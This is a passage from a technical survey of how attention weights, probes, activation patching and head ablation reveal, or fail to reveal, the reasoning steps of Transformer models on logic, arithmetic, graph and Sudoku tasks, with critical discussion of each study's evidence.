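SHAP, another Shapley-based method, found more of these symbols than LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. Both became less accurate as the grammars grew. For SHAP, the correlation between accuracy and the number of rules was between −0.88 and −0.97, depending on string length. But the classifiers were random forests, which have no attention weights, and they were not always correct. Yalcin and colleagues scored only the explanations of correct predictions, but a forest can classify a string correctly without using the symbols that the grammar marks as relevant.

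## Comparing attention with known proofs and solution steps

A logic gate combines its inputs in one step, but a proof also has an order, since a rule can't apply until its conditions hold. If a Transformer works through a proof internally, its attention might show which statements it uses and at what stage. Hou and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal values. They designed their probe, MechanisticProbe, to reconstruct the proof from the attention weights alone.

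### One number per statement and layer

Hou and colleagues first cut the weights down to a manageable number:

- **End of the input only.** For GPT-2 they keep the attention that the last token gives. For LLaMA they keep the attention that the tokens of the question give to each statement.
- **Average over heads.** This leaves one matrix per layer.
- **One value per statement (LLaMA only).** They average over the tokens of the statement, then take the largest result over the tokens of the question.
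- **Fewer layers (LLaMA only).** They remove the attention of one layer after another, mostly from the top down, as long as accuracy falls by less than 5 percent in total.

Suppose a statement and a question have two tokens each. The first question token gives the statement's tokens weights of 0.10 and 0.02, and the second gives them 0.04 and 0.06. The average is 0.06 for the first question token and 0.05 for the second, so the statement's value for that layer is the larger average, 0.06. When LLaMA answered ProofWriter questions with four solved examples in its prompt, 19 of its 32 layers remained, so each statement had 19 such values.

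Hou and colleagues prove that multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, as rollout does, would give nearly all the credit to the first token in a deep decoder, so they don't combine layers this way. Later work on position found the same bias.

### Two classifiers and a baseline

The probe predicts whether a statement belongs to the proof and, if it does, the statement's height in the proof tree. In ProofWriter, the facts that a proof starts from have height 0, and a rule that applies to them has height 1.

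For both questions, the probe uses nearest neighbours. It finds the labelled statements whose attention values are most similar to those of the new statement and gives it their most common label. Hou and colleagues chose this simple method to reduce the risk that the probe learns to solve the problems itself.

They measure success with the F1 score, computed for each label separately and then averaged. Accuracy would be misleading because most statements are not in the proof. If 2 of 16 statements are in the proof, a probe that always answers "not used" is 87.5 percent accurate, but its average F1 is only 47 percent.

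Attention in an untrained model can also differ between statements, for example because of their position. The probing score therefore measures how far the trained model closes the gap between a randomly initialised model and a perfect result:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

For the task of finding the second-smallest of 16 numbers, the F1 for the first question was 48.6 percent with random weights and 96.8 percent with GPT-2 trained on the task. The score is therefore (96.8 − 48.6)/(100 − 48.6), or about 94 percent.

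### GPT-2 and the $k$-th smallest number

For each $k$, Hou and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on 980,000 lists of numbers. For this task, the first question is whether a number is among the $k$ smallest, and the second is which of those numbers is the answer. The table gives results in percent. "Before" refers to the published GPT-2, which could not solve the task at all without this extra training.

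| $k$ | Accuracy after training | Used? Before | Used? After | Height? Before | Height? After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 7.1 | 92.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 93.7 | 20.7 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 20.7 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 92.6 | 24.8 | 86.9 | 11.2 | 95.1 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22.3 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 93.9 |

From the first few layers, the probe can identify the $k$ smallest numbers, but it can't reliably identify which of them is the answer until layer 10 of 12. Hou and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 first finds the $k$ smallest numbers and then selects the answer from them.

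The result for the $k$ smallest numbers supports this better than the result for the answer. A model that outputs a number from its input has to retrieve that number from the input, so almost any method of finding the answer could produce strong attention to it in the top layers. There is less reason to expect special attention to the smaller numbers unless the model uses them.

Results on harder lists also fit the two-step account. With 64 numbers instead of 16, accuracy fell to around 15 percent as $k$ rose to 32. The score for the $k$ smallest numbers stayed above 30 percent, while the score for the answer dropped to zero when $k$ reached about 20. The model could apparently still do some of the first step when it could no longer do the second.

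### LLaMA and ProofWriter

On ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues kept only proofs of depth 0, which use no rules, and depth 1, which use one. These make up 70 percent of the data. They also left out problems with more than one proof, which avoids having to choose between alternative sets of premises.

They compared LLaMA given four examples in the prompt with a version trained further on the task. The further-trained version answered every question correctly. The table gives the results for depth 1 in percent.

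| Statements in the problem | Accuracy, four examples | Used? Four examples | Used? Trained | Height? Four examples | Height? Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

With 24 statements, the probe can hardly find the ones that the proof needs, even though the trained model always answers correctly. On one-step science exam questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), the probe scored 97 percent on finding the relevant statements, but the model answered only 56 percent of the questions correctly. How well the probe can find the relevant statements from attention is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can solve the problem.

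The high scores for height are also less informative than they look. In a depth-1 proof, every statement at height 0 is a fact and the one at height 1 is a rule. The probe can tell them apart if LLaMA simply attends differently to "Alice is happy" and "if happy, then kind", which it might do because one of them begins with "if". Comparison with a random model corrects for differences in length or position, but not for a difference that LLaMA learned from ordinary text. A proof with two rules would be a better test, because the probe would have to identify which comes first. LLaMA was accurate enough for this test, since the trained version also answered every question of depth 2 and 3 correctly.

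The probe stopped getting better at finding the needed statements after layer 2, but it kept getting better at telling their height up to the middle layers. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that LLaMA first selects the useful statements and then reasons with them. But early layers could also find many useful statements by matching words. The question "Is Alice kind?" shares "Alice" with the fact that she is happy and "kind" with the rule from happy to kind, but it also shares "kind" with the distractor "if tired, then kind". One could test whether the selection goes beyond word matching by using problems in which every distractor shares as many words with the question as the needed statements do.

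### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a high probing score doesn't show that the model used the proof. A model that matched repeated words in its early layers but answered by counting the rules might still score well. In a milder but real case, the published GPT-2 had a probing score of up to 26 percent on finding the $k$ smallest numbers, a task it couldn't do.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it by removing attention heads, though only for GPT-2 on the number task. They sorted the heads by two measures. Some heads concentrate on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, wherever these appear in the list. Others concentrate on a particular position, whatever number is there.

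Removing the 10 percent of heads that focused most on rank caused a large drop in accuracy. Removing the 40 percent that focused most on position made little difference, and for $k = 1$ accuracy stayed high even without 90 percent of them. This comparison shows that GPT-2 can lose many heads and remain accurate.

Hou and colleagues conclude that the probing scores and the model's performance are causally related. The experiment shows only that GPT-2 needs heads that respond to the size of numbers, which any method of finding the $k$-th smallest would require. To show that the model works in two steps, one would have to disrupt the first step alone and check whether the second then picks the wrong number. The result also doesn't show whether LLaMA uses the premises on ProofWriter. For that kind of task, the better evidence is still Clark and colleagues' experiment, which removed critical sentences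 from a different model's input.

For LLaMA, Hou and colleagues instead correlated accuracy with the probing scores across 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems. The correlation was 0.71 for the height score, but only 0.27 for the score for finding the needed statements. They also negated one irrelevant statement in each problem, which should not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10 percent in samples with a height score below 70 percent and rose by around 4 percent in samples with high scores.

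These correlations could have a common cause, such as some problems being harder for both the model and the probe. Both accuracy and the height score fall as the number of statements grows. However, the score for finding statements falls faster and correlates much less with accuracy, so the number of statements can't fully explain the correlations.

### Reference attention masks

ProofWriter gives one proof for a whole answer, but for simple algorithms, one can specify which tokens are required for each output token. Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) do this in *Attend or Perish* for five tasks, including addition and multiplication. A program solves each problem and produces a reference mask, a table that marks which earlier tokens are needed to produce the next one.

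In their value assignment task, the model receives a table and a string to translate. With the table B1 E0 D1 A1 C0, the string ABBE becomes 1110. To write the final 0, the model needs the letter E in the string and the entry E0 in the table. The other four entries are irrelevant at that point.

Spiegel and colleagues trained three small language models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on these tasks and then tested them on longer inputs. All three could reverse strings of up to 10 characters with at least 95 percent accuracy. On strings of 11 to 50 characters, accuracy fell to 54 percent for Llama 3.2, 22 percent for Qwen2.5 and 6 percent for Gemma 3. On value assignment with larger tables and longer strings, none got more than about 1 percent of answers completely right. But on a task that requires tracking the contents of two memory registers,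 all three stayed above 88 percent accuracy with up to ten times as many commands.

To compare attention with the masks, they used rollout and calculated the share of each output token's score that went to the required tokens. The table gives these shares in percent for the model's correct and incorrect outputs.

| Model | Reversal, right | Reversal, wrong | Value assignment, right | Value assignment, wrong |
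|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 4.55 | 2.36 | 3.33 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.07 | 2.17 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.97 | 2.30 | 5.04 | 4.91 |

Even when a model was right, about 95 percent or more of the score went to tokens that the algorithm doesn't need. The models may still have used the required tokens. All three are decoder-only, so rollout favours the first token, and the worked examples in the prompt also receive some of the score. Spiegel and colleagues note that a model can spread attention over irrelevant tokens without harm if those tokens hardly change the result.

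They report a significant difference between right and wrong outputs throughout. For Qwen2.5 on value assignment, however, the difference is only 0.07 points, with stated margins of 0.03 and 0.06. Input length may also explain part of the larger differences, because longer inputs cause more errors and divide attention among more tokens. Comparing right and wrong outputs for inputs of the same length would separate the effect of length from that of correctness.

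A single head's attention is easier to interpret. In string reversal, Spiegel and colleagues found a head that attends to exactly the character the model must write next. On longer strings, this head still focused sharply, but often on a distant, wrong character rather than spreading its attention over neighbouring ones. They suspect that the model's position encoding fails at distances absent from the training data.

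They then selected the heads that gave the most attention to the required tokens on short inputs, about 10 percent of all heads, and increased those attention weights on long inputs. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models had failed to find the right token but could still use it once they had it. In string reversal, however, the required token is the answer, so the intervention comes close to giving the model the answer. On value assignment, raising all the selected weights did not help. Spiegel and colleagues had to raise only those already above a threshold, and the gain was sometimes smaller.

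### Comparing a model that succeeds with one that fails

Another approach is to give two models the same problem and compare their attention. Hsiao and Dutta (2025) do this in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, which tests 23 models of different sizes. They report that reasoning improves sharply above about 1.6 billion parameters, and use attention maps to explain the difference between their smallest and largest models.

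Hsiao and Dutta compared two models on proving "Wren is transparent" from "Sterpuses are transparent" and "Wren is a sterpus". Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, wrote a correct proof. GPT-2, with 117 million, ended with "Wren is a sterpus", which repeats a premise. Hsiao and Dutta stopped both models after the last "Wren is" and scored each token by the attention it received in the first head of the last layer. The tokens with high scores were "Every" and "is" in GPT-2, and "loud", "liquid" and "transparent" in Gemma 2. Hsiao and Dutta conclude that models which reason correctly attend more to the correct next token and to words of the right type, here adjectives.

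One proof and one head per model can't support such a general conclusion. Since head numbers are arbitrary, the first head in Gemma 2 has no particular connection to the first head in GPT-2. The models differ in training data and architecture as well as size. "Loud" and "liquid" don't appear in the problem, so they must come from the three worked examples in the prompt and are irrelevant to the proof.

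Hsiao and Dutta also compared the heads one by one. Excluding the first token, 13 of Gemma 2's 16 heads attended most to "transparent", the word it was about to write. In GPT-2, 4 heads attended most to "ster", the beginning of the wrong word it was about to write. So in both models, some heads attended to the word the model went on to copy, whether or not it was correct. This is better evidence of how the models produce words than of why only one of them could complete the proof. A more informative comparison would use many proofs from one model, some correct and some incorrect.

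### The QK-score

Tulchinskii and colleagues choose heads by testing all of them. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) give a model some premises, a statement and the answer "true" or "false". For each head, they compute

$$S(\text{answer}) = q_{\text{answer}} \cdot k_{\text{statement}}$$

Here $q_{\text{answer}}$ is the head's query vector for the answer token, and $k_{\text{statement}}$ is its key vector for the line break after the statement. If "true" gives the higher score, the head's prediction is "true". The score is the dot product the model uses to compute attention, taken before softmax and without the effect of position. A low attention weight can result from competition with other tokens, whereas a QK-score depends only on these two tokens.

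This method tests whether attention contains information about the *validity* of an inference. It is not an attribution method in the usual sense, because it gives one verdict per head and no score for the individual premises, so it can't show which rule the model used.

The main tests use PrOntoQA-OOD, a dataset with invented words, such as "jompus" in "every jompus is opaque", which prevent a model from relying on world knowledge. Tulchinskii and colleagues used 600 questions to find the best head for each type of problem, then measured its accuracy on at least 1,000 others. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the best head, followed by the accuracy of the model's own answer, which is whichever of "true" and "false" has the higher probability in the model's output. The first three columns use only modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".

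| Model | One step | Five steps | One step, five distractors | Five steps, several kinds of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 90.9 / 86.3 | 82.2 / 61.0 | 75.5 / 61.1 | 67.7 / 50.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 98.8 / 98.4 | 86.8 / 87.8 | 77.0 / 66.7 | 70.5 / 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.2 / 98.7 | 84.2 / 63.0 | 85.4 / 78.4 | 70.7 / 54.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B Instruct | 100 / 99.9 | 99.2 / 85.0 | 94.3 / 75.2 | 81.0 / 77.1 |

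The best head usually does better than the model, often by a wide margin on longer proofs. Luck in choosing among about a thousand heads can't explain this, because Tulchinskii and colleagues measured accuracy on new questions. But the head was chosen using 600 labelled questions, while the model was given no examples. The models also had to answer immediately, which is a particular handicap for the DeepSeek model because it was trained to write out its reasoning first.

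*Think, Align, Select*, a later paper by Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, suggests that this matters. It applied the method to multiple-choice questions from many subjects. When Qwen3-32B had to answer immediately, its accuracy was 23 percent, compared with 44 percent for its best head. When it could reason first, the model scored 38 percent and its best head 37 percent. Success on such varied questions also suggests that heads of this kind may track which answer the model favours, in logic or any other subject.

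### Transfer to other datasets

A head that recognises valid inferences should do so in any wording. Tulchinskii and colleagues therefore took heads that did well on PrOntoQA-OOD and, without selecting new ones, tested them on two datasets with ordinary words. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four reasoning depths. Each head's name gives its layer, then its number.

| Model and head | PARARULE Plus | Extended-Multi-LogiEval |
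|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, own answer | 48.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B, head (22, 26) | 64.5 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B, head (22, 24) | 64.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, head (21, 12) | 48.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B, head (22, 16) | 29.4 | 50.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, own answer | 63.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, head (22, 9) | 75.9 | 39.1 |

Some of the information transfers, since several heads remain well above chance where the DeepSeek model's own answers are no better than guessing. But no head is good on both datasets. Head (22, 16) is wrong about 70 percent of the time on PARARULE Plus, so its output is informative only if one knows to reverse it. Head (22, 9) in the Qwen model is the best head on one dataset but is right only 24 percent of the time on the simplest questions of the other. A head that detects logical validity should not be mostly right on one dataset and mostly wrong on another, so these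 heads probably respond at least partly to something else, such as the wording of the statement, that correlates positively with validity in some datasets and negatively in others.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also removed heads from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model to check whether it relies on them. On one-step modus ponens, accuracy fell from 86.3 to 81.4 percent without the 10 best heads, and to 84.7 percent on average without 10 random ones. On three-step problems, accuracy rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent without the best heads. On two-step problems, the main text reports 73.4 percent after removal, while the appendix reports 76.2 percent for the same test. The effect is small and inconsistent, so the heads may reflect validity without contributing much to the answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model also contribute to its reasoning and still work without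 these heads.

### Averaging heads and selecting them

Averaging attention across heads can hide a head that attends mostly to the needed statement. Suppose a layer has 32 heads and the problem has 24 statements. One head gives 0.64 of its attention to the needed statement and divides the rest evenly among the others, while the other 31 heads divide their attention evenly among all 24. In the first head, the needed statement gets about 41 times as much attention as any other. In the average over all 32 heads, it gets 0.060 and each of the others gets 0.041, a ratio of only about 1.5. Small differences in attention due to statement length or position could easily hide this gap.

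This may be why MechanisticProbe did so poorly at finding the needed statements in long ProofWriter problems. The obvious check would be to run the probe on individual LLaMA heads, but Hou and colleagues did not do this. They recognise that heads can have different functions, and expect this to matter most in models with few layers and many heads. Averaging similarly worsened results in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests on ordinary text.

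Average attention can still show which steps a deduction uses. *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Efficient and Effective LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that two Llama 3 models gave significantly more attention on average to the earlier steps that a deduction builds on than to other steps. The problems were family-relationship puzzles from the CLUTRR dataset. These models had already written out the intermediate conclusions, so they only had to attend to the right one, whereas LLaMA had to work through every step of a ProofWriter problem internally.

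Selecting heads reveals more of the signal, but it requires an answer key. Spiegel and colleagues used the reference masks, and Tulchinskii and colleagues used the correct answers. *ATTNPO* (2026) looks for heads that focus on essential steps of a written solution and ignore redundant ones, using steps on which three language models' labels agreed. Heads chosen this way will agree with the key on similar problems almost by design, so the agreement doesn't show that the model as a whole follows the proof. Examining heads without a key is also risky, because they do such different things. In one ProofWriter problem, *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) found that some heads of Qwen3-8B attend almost entirely to the current token.

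Whether selecting heads or averaging over them is more faithful depends on how many heads contribute to the model's reasoning. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the causal effect of individual heads and found that a small number account for most of the effect when a model selects a rule. If that holds more widely, an average over all heads consists mostly of attention that has little to do with the choice of rule.

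## Changing attention inside the model

If only a few heads carry out the reasoning, researchers can look for them by changing one head at a time and checking whether the answer changes. A heat map comes from a single run, so it can show only that high attention to a token occurred together with a certain answer. In an intervention, the researcher changes one head's output but not its inputs or the earlier layers, so any change in the answer must come from that head.

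### Patching and ablation on one question

Consider a problem from *A Implies B*, by Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024):

- **Rules:** "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- **Facts:** A and D are true, while B is false.
- **Question:** is C true?

The prompt also contains a few solved examples, which lead the model to begin with a fact that the shortest proof needs. Here the correct first token is "A", as in "A is true". If the question asked about E, the correct first token would be "D". Activation patching uses that second question as a contrast:

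1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logits of "A" and "D".
2. Run it on the contrast prompt, which asks about E, and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its saved output from step 2. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the model's preference has moved from "A" towards "D".

Suppose the logit of "D" minus the logit of "A" is −4 in the original run, 4 in the contrast run and 1 in the patched run. The patching score is then (1 + 4)/(4 + 4), or about 0.63. A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect on this difference, and a score of 1 means it moved the difference all the way to its value in the contrast run.

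In head ablation, the researcher sets a head's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the answer changes. Unlike patching, this requires no second prompt. Ablation tests whether the answer depends on the head at all, while patching tests whether the head carries information that differs between the two prompts. Zeroing is cruder than averaging because later layers may never receive a zero from that head in normal use.

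Researchers can also patch only part of a head. Replacing its query changes what the keys are matched against, replacing the keys changes how well other positions match the query, and replacing the values changes what the head copies from those positions.

### Four kinds of head

Hong and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B only on problems with "or", and the models wrote correct proofs for about 70 and 83 percent of them, respectively. They tested Gemma-2-27B on both "or" and "and", and it was right 86 percent of the time. On the "or" problems, a wrong proof always began with a wrong first token, so the patching experiments focus on the first token.

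Hong and colleagues found the 13 heads that matter most in Gemma-2-9B and sorted them into four families. The table describes one head from each family. The pair (19, 11) means head 11 in layer 19. The attention shares exclude the solved examples.

| Family | Example | Attends from | Attends mostly to | Share of attention | Part with a large patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | (19, 11) | "C" in the question | the conclusion of the rule about C | over 85% | query |
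| Rule-moving | (23, 6) | the last token of the prompt | "C" in the question | about 50% | value |
| Fact-processing | (26, 12) | the last token | the sentence with the right fact | about 60% | query |
| Decision | (30, 9) | the last token | the correct first token, "A" | about 80% | query |

Rule-locating heads first find the rule that ends in C and store information about it at the position of "C" in the question. Rule-moving heads carry that information to the end of the prompt. Fact-processing heads use it there to look up the facts, and decision heads then select the token to write. Feed-forward blocks mostly had patching scores below 0.1, apart from the one in the first layer.

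In the large models, most of this work starts only when the model reaches the question, although the rules and facts come first and the model could have worked out earlier that C is true. Small three-layer models that Hong and colleagues trained on the task do work out part of the answer in advance.

Hong and colleagues tested the role of the rule-locating heads with a contrast prompt that lists the two rules in the opposite order. The answer stays the same, but a head that takes its keys from this prompt should attend to the wrong place. Replacing the keys in the rules section did the most damage when applied to rule-locating heads, which is good evidence that these heads locate the rule by its content.

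They also tested whether the 13 heads are enough. They ran the original prompt but fixed every other attention head to its output from the contrast prompt, so only the chosen heads could respond to the original question. In the table, 1 means the model scores the correct token above the contrast prompt's token by its normal margin, and −1 means the contrast prompt's token leads by the same margin. The Mistral column uses that model's own heads.

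| Heads allowed to respond | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

A few heads thus account for nearly all of the model's response to the question. The feed-forward blocks' outputs could still change throughout, so the result doesn't mean that 13 heads could solve the problem alone.

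### When the attention pattern is the wrong guide

For three of the four families, a heat map of the right head would have highlighted the relevant part of the problem. The rule-moving heads are the exception because they attend to "C" in the question, and by that layer the position also contains information about the rule. A heat map of head (23, 6) alone would highlight the question and leave out the rule. Rollout could in principle trace the rule information back through head (19, 11), but only if averaging over heads did not weaken the link too much.

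In Mistral-7B, head (17, 25) attends mostly to the facts, as fact-processing heads do. Hong and colleagues used a contrast prompt, in which A is false and B is true, to check what the head does. Replacing the keys in the facts section had a clear effect only for one group of heads in layer 16, with a score of about 0.34. Head (17, 25) therefore doesn't seem to read the truth values directly, and they class it as a decision head, though its attention pattern alone would have classed it as a fact-processing head.

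Heads 20 to 23 in layer 15 of the same model also attend to the rule in question, though less accurately than the best rule-locating heads. Patching them with the contrast question had little effect, but patching their shared keys after swapping the rules noticeably raised the model's error.

The attention figures for decision heads are also limited because they include only problems that the model answered correctly. When the model is about to copy a token from the prompt, some heads will probably attend to that token whether or not it is correct, as Hsiao and Dutta found in GPT-2. The 80 percent figure in the table therefore helps to identify the head that does the copying, but it gives little evidence of how the model avoids mistakes.

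### The contrast prompt and backup heads

Patching can find only components that respond differently to the two prompts. A head that detects "implies" as the sign of a rule would behave the same whether the question is about C or E, so its patching score would be near zero even if the model needed it. Hong and colleagues accept this limit and define their circuit as the part of the model that responds to the question. They note that lower layers may do a lot of earlier processing that the test doesn't detect.

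The choice of contrast also affects which heads appear important. When Hong and colleagues swapped the rules in Gemma-2-9B, one of the strongest effects came from a pair of heads in layer 17 that are not among the 13. When they changed "and" to "or" in Gemma-2-27B, they found heads that attend to these words and strongly affect the answer. They say such heads seem to be absent or weak in the 9B model. But they studied that model only on problems with "or", so the word never changed, and the apparent difference between the models may come partly from the test.

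A backup component can cause the opposite error by hiding the effect of a head that the model uses. Suppose two heads both find the right rule and later layers need only one of them. Patching either head alone changes nothing, just as an OR gate with two true inputs still outputs true when one becomes false. Hong and colleagues ran into this problem in Mistral-7B, where groups of four heads share their keys and values and often do similar work. Patching a whole group revealed a strong effect in layer 9 that single-head patching had largely missed.

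For the same reason, the small effect that Tulchinskii and colleagues found when they removed their best heads is hard to interpret. Either the model didn't use those heads, or other heads compensated for their removal.

The test of the 13 heads fixed all the other heads to the contrast prompt, which prevented backup heads from helping. It therefore shows that the 13 heads are enough to change the answer without backups. Fixing the other heads also limits what the lower rows of that table show. When Hong and colleagues left out the decision heads, any backup decision heads were also fixed, so the collapse doesn't show that the intact model would fail without the decision heads they left out.

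### Heads behind a written chain of reasoning

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, used four kinds of contrast to deal with the first of these problems. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 logic problems with 8 to 18 facts and rules, along with example solutions in a fixed format. At each step, the model lists what it knows, chooses one or more premises, chooses a rule and writes the conclusion.

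Most tokens in these solutions were easy for the models to predict. The uncertain ones, with a probability below 0.8, came mainly where a model had to choose a premise, decide to stop adding premises or choose a rule. Nguyen and colleagues built contrast prompts for these choices by changing a fact, changing the conditions of rules in two ways, or switching the search order in the solved examples from breadth-first to depth-first.

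They also patch in the other direction, starting with the altered prompt, restoring a head's output from the original, and measuring how much of the original token's probability comes back. Restoring the output at the changed fact or rule identifies heads that read it, while restoring it at the token just before the choice identifies heads that help make the choice.

In all four models, the reading heads were mostly in earlier layers than the deciding heads. In tests of rule choice, restoring one head in the Llama model raised the probability of the original rule by over 30 percentage points, while the strongest heads in the Qwen models raised it by just over 12. Many heads had more than one role. In the Llama model, three heads in layers 10 and 11 helped read facts, whole rules and rule conditions, so a single label such as "fact head" would describe them poorly.

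Nguyen and colleagues then set the outputs of the most important heads to zero. Removing all three groups, about 3 percent of the heads, reduced the share of correct reasoning steps to nearly zero in every model. Removing a single group, about 1 percent of the heads, did more harm than removing 3 percent at random. On two established datasets, Phi-4's final answers fell to about the level of guessing, although it still wrote in the required format. It got 44.6 percent correct on PrOntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2 percent on ProofWriter, which has three.

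The heads are not specific to logic, though. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing one group did about as much damage as removing random heads, but removing all three groups did substantially more. Heads chosen for their large effects may be important for copying and looking things up in a prompt. A stricter comparison would remove heads that are in the same layers and have equally large effects on another task that requires looking things up.

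### Information that moves before anyone looks

Merging premises at intermediate positions creates a larger problem for attention scores than the rule-moving heads do. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a six-layer decoder with one head per layer. The model receives the shuffled edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. Each edge works like an if-then rule, so the path is a chain of such rules. The model solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

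Suppose the path is R, A, B, G, so the list includes the edges R→A, A→B and B→G. To write the first step from R, the model works backwards:

1. In layer 1, the second token of each edge takes in information about the first. The last token of the prompt takes in the goal, G.
2. In layer 2, the last token attends to the "G" in the edge B→G and copies B from it.
3. In layer 3, it attends to the "B" in A→B and copies A, which is the correct next step.

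At the last step, the model copies A from the position of "B", so a heat map of that attention would highlight "B", not the "A" beside it. Probes confirm that the information moved. After layer 1, a probe could identify the whole edge from its second token with an F1 score of 1.00, but the score was only 0.19 from its first token.

Adding the scores of both tokens in an edge would solve this part of the problem, but it would not help with longer paths. The model handles those by working backwards from several nodes at once and storing partial paths at positions it no longer uses, including commas. The last token then attends to these positions and joins the partial paths. Its attention can therefore point to a comma that stores information from several premises.

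To test whether the model uses the stored paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at those positions after layer 4 with vectors from another tree. The replacement had no effect for paths of up to four steps, a minimal effect at five steps, and a significant effect beyond that. This matches the proposed mechanism, since a six-layer model that uses one layer to merge edges can climb only five steps from the goal. The satisfiability model in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* also groups tokens in its first layer, so attention in its later layers is similarly ambiguous.

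To test the explanation itself, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output in cases where the explanation predicts that nothing should change. If the head in layer 3 really finds the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. The measure is the share of performance that survives the exchange:

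$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the test, and "random" means a model that gives every token the same logit. For paths of up to five steps, close to 100 percent survived. This is stronger evidence than a large patching effect, because a head can affect the answer without doing what the researcher thinks it does. On longer paths, the explanation failed for the last two layers, which also did something else.

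### Attention that counts against a token

When the path is too long, those last two layers help the model make an informed guess. They pick out the current node's children and favour those with children of their own, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end.

The two heads work by elimination, attending to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its second node and raises the logit of its first. The logits of the current node's children are therefore not lowered, and those of children with outgoing edges are raised, so they end up higher than the rest. The heat map would look inverted, because the edges that lead to the plausible next steps receive the least attention.

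Attention also rules out options in a Transformer trained to solve Sudoku, a puzzle in which each row, column and three-by-three box of a grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes a model with eight layers of eight heads each that completed 97.5 percent of new grids correctly. Many heads in its middle layers concentrate on one row, column or box, or on a group of three. These heads lower the logits for placing a digit there if it is already present and raise them if it is absent.

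Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages and measured the logits of illegal placements. The control was a region of the same type that the head didn't specialise in.

| Head | Region it attends to | Change in that region | Change in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
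| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Without the head, illegal digits become more likely in its region and slightly less likely elsewhere. The heads therefore enforce the constraints that their attention patterns suggest, at least in the three cases tested. But the attention pattern alone wouldn't show that strong attention to a 5 lowers the chance of writing another 5 in the same row.

The model makes its final choice of digit outside attention, so an attention heat map could not show this step. When only one digit is possible in a cell, one or two neurons in the last feed-forward block detect this and raise the logits of all nine digits there. The correct digit nearly always has the highest logit of the nine already, so the model chooses it. In boards with two such cells, replacing the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages cut the probability of that cell's correct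 digit by 0.59 on average and slightly raised the logit for the other cell.

### Testing a circuit that theory predicts

The circuits so far were found by searching a trained model and then interpreting the results, so the interpretations could be more favorable than the evidence supports. A firmer test starts with a prediction. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) takes its prediction from B-RASP, a small programming language for describing what Transformers with a simplified form of attention can compute. B-RASP has the same expressive power as linear-time temporal logic. But a proof that a Transformer can run a program doesn't show that training will produce that program.

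Their task is to add 1 to a binary number, for example to turn 1011 into 1100. The predicted circuit computes each output bit in three operations:

1. **Retrieval** copies the input bit at the same place.
2. **Carry** is true if all the lower bits are 1, so it is an AND.
3. **Output** is the XOR of the first two results.

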